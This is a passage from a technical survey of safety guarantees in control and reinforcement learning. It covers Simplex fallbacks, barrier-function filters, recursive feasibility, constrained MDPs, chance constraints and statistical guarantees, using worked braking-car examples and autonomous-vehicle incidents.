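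The decision module has to switch before the system leaves the recoverable set. It runs once per cycle, so it must allow for everything that can happen before the next cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule in which the module shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one cycle and switches when the state leaves the smaller set. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module instead predicts the next state from the advanced controller's proposed command and switches if that state would not be recoverable.

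Suppose the car's decision module runs every 0.1 s and the car can speed up as hard as it can brake. In one cycle at full acceleration, the car covers 0.325 m and reaches 3.5 m/s, then needs 1.225 m to stop. A rule that doesn't use the proposed command must therefore switch to braking 1.55 m from the wall. If the command is to coast, the predictive rule can delay braking until the car is 1.2 m from the wall, because the car will cover 0.3 m and then need 0.9 m to stop.

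The designer must prove that the baseline controller never leaves the recoverable set and that the margin covers a full cycle. The guarantee also assumes that the software runs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. The guarantee fails if an operating system crash stops the decision module or the baseline controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore argues that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, must cover the sensors, power, processors and memory that both controllers share.

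Switching back to the advanced controller needs its own rule, because repeated switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* uses dwell-time theory to decide when to switch back. Dwell time is how long a system must stay under one controller before the next switch.

The size of the recoverable set determines how often the baseline controller interrupts. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the set is unsafe and underestimating it causes premature switching. They reduce premature switching by certifying regions for several recovery controllers in advance and selecting among them at run time according to current conditions.

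### A stored plan as the fallback

A predictive safety filter searches in every cycle for a safe N-step plan that ends in a terminal safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use the last successful plan as the fallback when the search fails. Their filter then proceeds as follows:

- In each of the next N − 1 cycles, it solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, unless the full problem has become solvable.
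- When the old plan has run out, the system is in the terminal set and a terminal controller takes over.

The shorter problem has a solution because the unused part of the old plan solves it. If the car has a six-step plan that ends at a standstill and the full problem fails in the next cycle, the remaining five steps still stop the car in time.

Here, the failure of the optimisation itself triggers the fallback. The proof requires the system to be where the old plan predicted at that moment, which an exact model ensures. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints so that, with a chosen probability, the real state stays within a widening tube around the plan.

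Even with an exact model, the full problem can become infeasible, because Wabersich and Zeilinger require less of the terminal set than standard predictive control does. Their terminal controller must satisfy the constraints forever, but it may let the state leave the terminal set. The previous plan, extended by one step, may therefore end outside that set. If the set is invariant, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* requires, the extended plan always ends inside it and the problem stays feasible.

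*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves a similar result for linear systems. If the system starts in the terminal set or at a state where the optimization problem is feasible, the scheme always supplies a safe input, even if the problem is infeasible for arbitrarily many steps.

Planning ahead without such a proof does not guarantee that the constraints stay feasible. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) argues that planning over several steps makes infeasibility less likely than correcting one input at a time, but it leaves recursive feasibility to future research.

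### Handing over before the QP fails

A barrier filter can also start handing over to a backup controller while its QP still has a solution. *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) starts with a backup controller that keeps the state inside a small backup set once it is there. In each cycle, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state over a fixed horizon. The barrier function h is roughly the minimum of the safety margins along the simulated path and the margin by which the path ends inside the backup set.

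For the braking car, the smallest distance to the wall under full braking is p − v²/10, the valid barrier function from the first example. Simulating full braking gives the same boundary, so no one has to derive the formula.

A minimum has kinks at which its derivative is undefined, so Rabiee and Hoagg use a soft minimum,

softmin(z₁, …, z_N) = −(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρz₁) + … + e^(−ρz_N)),

which is smooth and lies slightly below the true minimum. A larger ρ brings it closer. Before solving the QP, they compute

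β(x) = the largest value of ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x) − ε) over all allowed inputs u,

where α is a constant gain and ε a margin. The QP has a solution exactly when β ≥ 0, and a linear program is enough to compute β. The handover depends on the smaller of β and h − ε. Above a chosen threshold, the filter applies the QP's input. Between the threshold and zero, it mixes in more and more of the backup's input, and below zero it applies only the backup.

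The margin ε covers the gaps between simulated points. If the points are T_s seconds apart, every moment on the path is within T_s/2 seconds of one. Rabiee and Hoagg require ε ≥ ½T_s l_φ l_s, where l_φ is the maximum rate at which the state can change under the backup and l_s is the most the safety margin can change per unit change in state. For a car that never exceeds 3 m/s, with points 0.1 s apart, this comes to 0.29 m. With a smaller ε, their theorem guarantees only that if the system leaves the safe set between points, it will return by the next one. That does not prevent a collision when the boundary is a wall.

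Suppose ε is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 and α is 2. If we ignore the small effect of smoothing, the handover for a car moving at 3 m/s starts 1.4 m from the wall and ends at 1.2 m. At 1.3 m, the QP's solution is 4.67 m/s² of braking and the filter applies 4.83 m/s².

Jäger and colleagues warn that blended controllers are hard to verify, because two inputs that are each sound can cancel each other. Rabiee and Hoagg's filter avoids this by applying the backup alone near the edge of the region from which the backup works, and the backup keeps the system in that region by construction. The safety proof therefore depends on the backup and on ε, while the QP affects only performance.

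### When the answer comes late

A fallback for solver timeouts must be ready before the deadline. A stored plan works only if the filter can follow it without solving another optimisation problem. The shortened problem in Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm is itself an optimisation, so it could also miss the deadline. With an exact model, the filter can replay the stored inputs, but if there are disturbances it also needs a precomputed feedback rule to keep the system near the plan.

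If the plan ends at a standstill among fixed obstacles, the solver can be arbitrarily late. The driving controller whose slowest solve took 5.74 seconds would need such a plan to cover that delay, because a car coasting at 3 m/s travels 17 m in that time.

A soft-minimum filter has to simulate the backup controller and solve a linear program and a quadratic program in every cycle. If this takes too long, the backup controller must take over without the results, and the proof needs an extra margin for the missed cycle. Rabiee and Hoagg's margin covers only the gaps between simulated points.

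Jäger and colleagues avoid most online computation by comparing the current state with regions they certified in advance. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period. The guarantee depends on the worst case, and a measured maximum is weaker than a proven limit on execution time.

### Why a certified fallback proves recursive feasibility

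Let R be a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the fallback controller. Suppose a filter accepts an input if it leads to a state in R and rejects it otherwise. When the system is in R, the fallback's input keeps it there, so the filter can accept at least one input. Any input it accepts leads to a state in R, where the same argument applies, so the filter's problem is recursively feasible.

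Conversely, if a safety problem is recursively feasible, a controller that always applies one of its solutions is a certified fallback, because it keeps the system in the set of states where the problem has a solution. Proving that a fallback works at every switch is therefore the same task as proving that the filter always has an input that satisfies its constraints.

Slack is unnecessary within R as long as the model is correct. Outside R, the designer needs a recovery method, such as the later one by Wabersich and Zeilinger, which uses slack.

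A version of the argument works for probabilities. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to minimise the risk of a violation. The task policy may take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is within that step's budget. The budgets add up to no more than the total limit, so with a limit of 0.05 over 100 steps, each step may risk 0.0005. Small risks therefore cannot accumulate past the limit as they can under a relative shield. The proof requires the backup policy to meet the total limit from every starting state, and the shield has to assess each action's risk correctly.

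### Proving feasibility before deployment

A stricter position is that a safety computation should not be deployed until it has been proved to have a solution in every state it can encounter. Kim, Corsi and colleagues take this position for shields with continuous states and actions. They call a shield proper if it can satisfy its rules for every observation and every history, which logicians call realizability.

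Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that the rules can all hold in some situation. For example, a robot may have one rule against collisions and another against returning to a place it has just left. It can obey both in an open room but not in a dead end, so the rules are satisfiable but not realizable. Kim and colleagues check realizability before deployment, and if the check fails, the designer has to change the system.

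The check is certain to finish only when the current state and action determine every future value that the rules mention. The method also assumes that the safety-relevant dynamics are deterministic and that the designer knows them.

A realizable rule can still fail to keep an agent safe. Kim and colleagues introduce their notation with a deliberately simple example, in which an agent at position x moves by a and must never go below zero. Their rule forbids a < −1 whenever x < 1. Some action always satisfies this rule, so it is realizable. But it still allows an agent at 0.5 to move by −0.9 and end up at −0.4. Forbidding every a < −x would prevent this. Both rules pass the realizability check, so the check can't distinguish between them.

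For systems with limited inputs, backup barrier functions can prove feasibility starting from a small set. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) certify only a base set around an equilibrium, and a simple linear controller keeps the system inside it. A learned policy steers the system there from elsewhere. The policy needs no certificate, because simulating it from the current state shows whether the system will reach the base set safely. A poorly trained policy therefore shrinks the usable region without making it unsafe. Yun and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to 10 state dimensions, including a quadrotor, and observed no violations.

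In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) start with several hand-designed backups and train another while the system explores. In their pendulum simulation, the safe region grew during training with no violations.

Researchers disagree somewhat about when backup barriers are feasible. Yun and colleagues impose a barrier condition at every point of the simulated path and state that the backup controller's input always satisfies all of these conditions. Rabiee and Hoagg write that an earlier method with many such conditions does not guarantee a feasible quadratic program.

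The braking car shows that a claim that a backup barrier is always feasible is incomplete unless it specifies α. At 3 m/s and 1 m from the wall, the car can still stop. The condition at the start of the simulated path is −3 + α(1) ≥ 0, which does not contain the input because braking cannot change the current speed instantly. With α(h) = 2h, the condition fails whatever the car does. With α(h) = √(10h), full braking satisfies the condition along every path that stops in time, because √(10p) ≥ |v| is equivalent to p ≥ v²/10.

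### Verifying a filter after training

Designers can also learn a filter first and look for a proof afterwards. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the coefficients of a safety QP without giving the training algorithm a model of the system. They then search for a state in the safe set and a proposed input for which the QP's output would take the system out of the set. If no such pair exists, the filter keeps the system safe at every later step.

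Several conditions limit what this certificate proves:

- The search uses the system's true linear dynamics, so verification needs the model that training did without.
- The proof assumes that the solver reaches the exact optimum. Yin and colleagues found that about ten iterations gave good performance, but a certified filter must run until it converges.
- The search problem is nonconvex, so a solver that stops at a local optimum could miss a counterexample.
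- The search covers only states at which the learned QP has a solution. The designer must show separately that it has one everywhere in the safe set, since more iterations cannot solve an infeasible problem.

### What the stricter position costs

A proof in advance usually covers a smaller region than the system could safely use. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the most general method for computing the largest safe set, quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and Krasowski and colleagues put the limit at about four. Simpler methods can handle more variables but may leave out much of the set. Simulating a backup controller over a longer horizon enlarges the region, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that it also makes the prediction more sensitive to noise.

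All these proofs depend on a model. Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply without an adequate safety model, and they also warn that an overly cautious safety check could leave an automated vehicle standing at the side of the road forever.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering does not have to reduce performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set in which it can stay safe. A learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the filtered environment then achieves the same long-run reward as the best policy that never violates the constraints.

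A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. Every filtered policy is also safe, so none can do better than the best safe policy, though an unsafe policy might still earn more reward.

By this result, any performance lost to filtering comes from the difference between the filter's safe set and the largest possible safe set. If a filter is designed for weaker brakes than the car has, for example, it blocks some safe policies, possibly including the fastest one.

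Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a safe stop. This filter allowed no violations. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

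This is encouraging evidence for filters that are good but imperfect. The theorem doesn't cover either filter, since nobody has shown that the learned fallback finds every state from which the car could stay safe. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because the walls and obstacles don't move and a stationary car is safe.

### Testing "stop safely" on public roads

Stopping is an attractive fallback because a stopped vehicle stays where it is without further control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives it as a standard example for ground vehicles and aircraft that can land vertically. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their designers use a safe circling pattern instead.

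On a public road, other vehicles can hit a stopped car. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers therefore often prove legal or passive safety, which does not count a collision as a violation if others cause it and the vehicle cannot avoid it. They also know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles in a predictive filter's terminal set and still prove that a safe action always exists.

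SAE International's J3016 standard (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the result of a fallback. It defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition requires only that the risk be reduced and sets no limit on how much may remain.

A fallback can be dangerous when it starts in the wrong state, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that the car moved about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h).

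In its recall report to the US road safety regulator the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to move out of traffic when the car should have remained stationary. Leaving the traffic lane often reduces risk, but it requires that nobody is under the car. The software selected the wrong fallback, although no optimiser had run out of solutions. A certificate for the pull-over manoeuvre would have had to cover that selection.

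A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested a more cautious response. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the resulting delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

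Waiting for confirmation may be sensible for one car at one junction, but during the power cut many cars needed the same remote staff at once, and their waiting affected everyone else on the road. A proof about a single vehicle would not cover this, because the cars' fallback depended on a shared resource.

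## Guarantees about averages and probabilities

Some safety guarantees are soft from the start because they limit an average cost or a probability, so a system can violate its constraint in some runs and still meet the guarantee. The amount of violation allowed depends on what the limit averages over, which may be time steps, whole runs, rounds of training or random samples of test data.

### Limits on expected cost

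Reinforcement learning researchers often express safety as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which actions have costs as well as rewards. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as maximising the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. Both expectations are averages over all the randomness in an episode, which comes from the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses.

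Suppose the limit on average cost per episode is 25. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode meets it, and so does one with a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%. If 25 stands for a few scrapes and 250 for a wrecked robot, most owners would not consider these policies equally safe.

The second pattern can be optimal. Suppose a robot has a slow route that earns a reward of 8 at no cost and a fast route that earns 10 at a cost of 250. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route in 10% of episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy for a CMDP may have to randomise in this way.

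If costs are never negative, a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode still means that at most 10% of episodes can cost 250 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 25 by itself.

Most CMDPs also discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a policy can lower its expected cost by colliding later. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast limits on expected cost with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step and which engineers often enforce with a safety filter.

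### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty. The algorithm trains the policy on

reward − λ × cost,

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, as in the exact penalties for slack. After measuring the policy's average cost, it updates λ to

λ + α × (average cost − d),

with a step size α. The price of a violation therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

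In the two-route example, the fast route earns 2 more reward and adds 250 more cost, so the break-even value of λ is 2/250 = 0.008. The best policy always takes the fast route when λ is below this value and never does when λ is above it. Each round of training with the fast route raises λ by 225α, and each round with the slow route lowers it by 25α. If the algorithm finds the best policy in every round, it ends up choosing the fast route in about one round in ten. The average cost over training approaches 25, but every episode in the fast-route rounds has a cost of 250.

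Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, but they also correct a violation only after measuring it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the Lagrangian method guarantees safety only once it has converged, not for the policies it produces during training.

Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the limit d. If none does, the average cost exceeds d and λ grows forever. The penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so the algorithm moves towards the policy with the lowest cost. As with slack in a QP, the computation never fails, so an engineer has to look at λ or the measured cost to notice that the limit is infeasible.

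### When a policy update has no solution

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to control the cost during training as well. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. Each step maximises an estimate of the reward under two constraints:

- The estimated expected cost must not exceed d.
- The new policy must stay within a trust region around the old one. The algorithm measures the distance by the average KL divergence, which reflects how much the action probabilities change, and this must not exceed δ.

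The trust region is necessary because the estimates come from data that the old policy collected. Even inside it they contain errors, so Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how far the new policy's actions can shift the expected cost in the worst state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway. For a limit of 25, the bound therefore restricts the policy only if ε is below about 0.054.

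The paper's abstract accurately calls this near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration, although a later passage claims that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps are too small to be practical.

After a bad step, the policy may exceed the limit by so much that no policy in the trust region meets it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost and ignores the reward. The bound above does not cover this step, because it applies to solutions of the constrained problem. Achiam and colleagues also suggest shaping the cost to make it stricter during training, which leaves a margin for errors.

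Later work changes the recovery step but still does not guarantee that it succeeds. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that CPO failed to satisfy its constraint in a 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues, and proposes a recovery step that reduces cost while preserving as much reward as possible. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that approximation errors can make even a recovery update violate the constraints, so its method follows every update with a search for a shorter step that satisfies them.

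*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits a percentile of the cost instead of its mean. Such a value-at-risk constraint might require the cost to stay below 25 in 95% of episodes, which would rule out the policy that has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit on the mean, the algorithm reduces the mean. If some policy meets it but none meets a stricter condition that accounts for the spread of costs, the algorithm works towards that condition. Otherwise it improves the reward. According to the paper, none of these updates guarantees that the value-at-risk constraint is met.

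### A shaped reward and an enforced constraint

All of these methods act on training. When the finished policy runs, nothing checks its individual actions. Kim measured how much such a check adds in a simulated crowd, using two policies trained with PPO. The base policy had an ordinary navigation reward, while the other also received a penalty for violating a barrier condition. Kim tested both with and without a barrier-based QP that filtered their actions at run time, in 500 new episodes per setting. With 20 moving obstacles, the collision rates were:

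| Policy | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward with barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The shaped reward prevented 19 collisions in 500 episodes, and the filter prevented 43 for the base policy. With the filter in place, the shaped reward made a difference of only five episodes, which could easily be chance.

Kim calls a policy trained with such a penalty safety-informed. The penalty makes unsafe actions less attractive, but the policy can still choose them if they earn enough other reward. The filter removes unsafe actions from the available choices, at least when its QP has a solution. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to the robot's input limits, which can make the constraints for several obstacles incompatible, and to discrete time steps and numerical tolerances.

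### From one step to a whole run

A chance constraint directly limits the probability of a violation. The limit is meaningful only if the designer specifies the period it covers. With a 1% risk per step, for example, the probability of at least one violation over 100 independent steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A limit of 1% risk per step allows very different risks per run, depending on how violations at different steps are correlated. If 1% of robots have a faulty sensor that makes every step unsafe, the risk is 1% per step and also 1% per run. If every 100-step run contains exactly one violation, at a random step, the risk is still 1% per step but 100% per run.

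The union bound avoids any assumption about how violations are related. It states that the probability of at least one violation is no larger than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. As with RECREG's budgets, a limit of 1% over 100 steps allows 0.01% at each:

| Risk per step | Union bound over 100 steps | Risk per run if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
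| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% |

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to turn a limit on expected cost into a chance constraint on the whole run. The cost is the number of unsafe steps in a run. If the expected cost is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step during the run is also at most δ, because any run with an unsafe step has a cost of at least 1.

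A policy can meet a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe area but exceed the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose a robot enters an unsafe area in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps each time. It meets a 1% limit on the probability per run, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5 per run, which is 50 times the limit of 0.01. Limiting the expected number of steps also keeps the probability within the limit, but it can reject acceptable policies.

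Discounting weakens the conversion because late violations count for less, and Mestres and colleagues prove by how much. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 over 500 steps, their humanoid robot's episode length, raises the guaranteed limit from δ to about 30δ, so a target of 1% per run would become about 30%. They show that a stricter cost limit can compensate.

They also tried training with the chance constraint itself, which scores a run only on whether it stayed safe throughout. Learning tended to stall, possibly because this signal is sparse, so they used the cumulative cost instead.

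### Slack on the risk limit

A chance constraint can become infeasible too. Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions*, steer a simulated car through highway traffic with noisy measurements of the other vehicles. They use a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. In the simplest version, the controller keeps the expected growth rate of B at or below some b ≥ 0. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within a window of length T is then at most B₀ + bT, where B₀ is the current value. To keep this below a limit p, the controller needs

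b ≤ (p − B₀)/T.

With p = 0.1, T = 1 and B₀ = 0.04, the growth rate b can be at most 0.06. If another car cuts in and B₀ jumps to 0.15, the inequality requires a negative b. The method does not allow this, so the program is infeasible.

Yaghoubi and colleagues therefore add slack s to the right-hand side and penalize it heavily. The guaranteed limit on the risk becomes p + sT. In the example, a slack of 0.05 restores a solution and raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.15. As with slack on a barrier condition, there is no fixed limit unless someone bounds s in advance. In their simulation, the slack was positive at two instants when the original program had no solution, and the computed risk bound exceeded 0.1 at both.

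Their plot of the risk makes this easy to see, but the limit of 0.1 covers less than a reader might assume:

- It applies to one look-ahead window. The simulation lasted for more than 11 windows, and if each were independent and at the limit, the probability of a collision over 11 of them would be 69%.
- The overall risk they report is the largest risk from any single nearby vehicle. For the risk of hitting any of them, the union bound requires the sum.
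- The proof needs the position estimates to stay within 0.5 of the truth for the entire run with 99% probability. Yaghoubi and colleagues chose these values because the error was below 0.5 for over 99% of the data in their simulations, which appears to be a share of moments and not of runs.

### What the 1 − δ in RL-CBF covers

Cheng and colleagues take the probability 1 − δ in RL-CBF's theorem from the error bars of their Gaussian process, which they introduce as confidence intervals at a given state. This confidence is about 95% when the error bars extend two standard deviations on each side. Under the theorem, however, a set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, which appears to apply the same probability to a whole run.

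The proof shows that if the true dynamics lie within the error bars, the barrier condition holds for the next step. It then applies the condition repeatedly without counting the steps or adding up their failure probabilities. As written, it therefore supports a safety probability of 1 − δ for one step. If the model's errors were independent from step to step, the chance of staying within 95% error bars for 100 steps would be 0.6%.

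The actual risk may be much lower. A Gaussian process usually makes similar errors at neighbouring states, so misses tend to occur together. A miss is also harmless when the system is far from the boundary. But neither point proves that a whole run is safe, because that proof requires the error bars to be correct simultaneously at every state the system visits.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) starts from a result of this stronger kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error bars contain the true dynamics at every state and action in every episode. This requires error bars that are wider and that grow with the information gain, a measure of how much the model can learn from the data. For example, with four state variables, δ = 0.05, an information gain of 10 and a bound of 1 on the initial model's error, the error bars extend about 6.5 standard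 deviations instead of 2. A filter like RL-CBF's would need more slack with error bars this wide.

Vignola and colleagues draw many plausible models of the system instead of using a barrier filter, and accept a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. With enough draws, at least one model is probably close to the real system, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. They also assume that some known policy meets the limit, with a margin, in every initially plausible model. This keeps the set of acceptable policies from becoming empty as long as the error bars are correct.

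Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that the policy meets the limit on expected cost in every episode of training. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 90% chance that every policy's average cost is within the limit, but any of these policies may still crash in a particular run. Vignola and colleagues leave guarantees for individual states to future work.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

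Statistical guarantees rely on data instead of a model. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound limits the probability that a run violates the constraint and gives a confidence level that the sampled runs were representative enough for that limit to hold.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample 1,000 runs of a trained policy and fit two barrier functions to them, one strict and one generous. The states between the two barriers are those whose safety is most uncertain, so they continue training from starting states that lead there. With δ = 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence, they report these lower and upper bounds on the violation probability:

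| Task | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

The extra training narrowed the bounds, but an upper bound of 0.15 still permits a violation in 15 runs out of 100. The 99.9% describes the sampling of the test runs, not the probability that a run is safe.

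The published bounds may also be too low. According to the theorem Prashant and Easwaran rely on, if none of 1,000 runs contains a violation and the barrier has a single adjustable parameter, the violation probability could still be 0.7%. The simplified formula they use to calculate their results gives zero in that case.

PAC bounds also assume that the sampled runs represent those in deployment, so a bound from testing a car on dry roads doesn't apply on wet ones. This may be the hardest assumption to satisfy for a robot that leaves the laboratory, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial.

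### Conformal filters and long-run error rates

Conformal prediction is another way to turn past errors into a guarantee. Suppose a model has made 99 test predictions, and a designer wants a margin that the next error will exceed at most 20% of the time. The designer sorts the errors and uses the 80th smallest as the margin. The next error then has at least an 80% chance of staying within it.

This works if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Successive states of a moving robot are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal inference avoids the assumption by adjusting the margin as errors occur, but it provides a different guarantee.

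Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a filter called ACoFi. A neural network estimates how safe the task policy's proposed action is. ACoFi subtracts a margin from this estimate and switches to a learned safe policy if the result is too low. One step later, it compares the estimate with an updated value and records an error if safety fell by more than the margin allowed. It then changes its working error rate α_t by

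α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − error),

where α is the target rate, λ is now a learning rate and the error is 1 or 0. A lower α_t produces a larger margin.

Huriot and colleagues use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is an error. Starting from α_t = 0.2, five errors in a row bring it to zero, and the filter then switches to the safe policy whatever the network's estimate. Because α_t cannot drift far, the average error rate, measured against the safety bound, must approach 20% or less. From the same starting value, the theorem allows the error rate to exceed 20% by up to 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps, or 217 errors in total, and by up to 17 points over 100 steps.

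The guarantee therefore concerns a long-run average over steps, so a single run could contain a fatal error and still have an excellent average. The errors are also differences between two outputs of learned networks, so if a network wrongly rates both the current state and the next one as safe, ACoFi records no error. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is soft and that they do not certify the safe policy the filter switches to.

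In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the learned safety value fell below zero in an average of 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. The ACoFi figure is 3.6% of steps, well below the 20% the theorem permits. Both filters reduced task performance from about six goals per run to about one. Adapting the threshold improved safety as measured by the network itself, but the comparison does not include a count of actual collisions.

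### Experiments outside the theorems

Some of these researchers also say that their theorems do not cover their experiments. Mestres and colleagues prove that training keeps the constraint violation below a small bound with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where K is the number of policy updates and δ̄ is the failure probability of each. This probability comes from another union bound, and the guarantee needs very accurate estimates at every update. If every estimated quantity lies between −1 and 1, their formula requires about 49 billion runs per update for a network with 100,000 parameters, 1,000 updates, 99% overall confidence and a sampling error of 0.01.

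They state that their experiments meet neither this requirement nor the theorem's limit on step size. They also have no tight limits on the bias of their estimates, and this bias enters the bound directly. The theorem also assumes that every update problem has a solution. When a problem has no solution, the algorithm moves in the direction that reduces the estimated violation, much like CPO's recovery step.

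The trained policies nevertheless performed well. In simulation, a humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than under ordinary PPO, and the policies ran on a real robot without further training. A small drone avoided moving obstacles in the same way. Mestres and colleagues describe their guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well on the squatting task when they chose the penalty's weight well, but they found no clear way to choose it in advance.

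Vignola and colleagues face a similar gap. They prove their theorem for Gaussian processes but control a real remote-controlled race car with an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem's 1 − 2δ guarantee does not apply to the car. They also report that far fewer sampled models than the theorem requires were enough in practice. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its limit on collision energy, while a version that relied on the average prediction alone incurred higher costs. These results support checking a policy against several plausible models.

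## What satisfaction rates count and leave out

When a theorem doesn't cover an experiment, the main evidence of safety is a satisfaction rate, the measured share of steps, episodes or test cases in which the system met its constraint. Two engineers can correctly calculate very different rates from the same runs.

### One set of runs, several percentages

Suppose an engineer runs 100 test episodes of a controller with slack. In 90 of them the slack stays at zero and the system is safe throughout. In the other 10 the controller has to relax its constraint at some point, and four of these episodes end in a crash.

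| What the rate measures | Episodes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No crash, among episodes without relaxation | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| No crash, among all episodes | 96 of 100 | 96% |
| Safe under the original guarantee throughout | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Relaxed constraint met | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The 100% in the first row is a useful check on the theory, because a crash without any relaxation would mean the model or the code is wrong. It is misleading as a measure of safety because it excludes all ten episodes in which the controller was in difficulty. The 96% estimates how often the system will avoid a crash under the same conditions, and the 90% is the share of episodes that the original proof covers. The last row is uninformative because a large enough slack satisfies the relaxed constraint in any state.

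Even these four rates don't show how often the system met its original safety constraint. Six episodes included relaxation but no crash. The system may have left the safe set and returned in any of them, so the rate could be anywhere from 90% to 96%.

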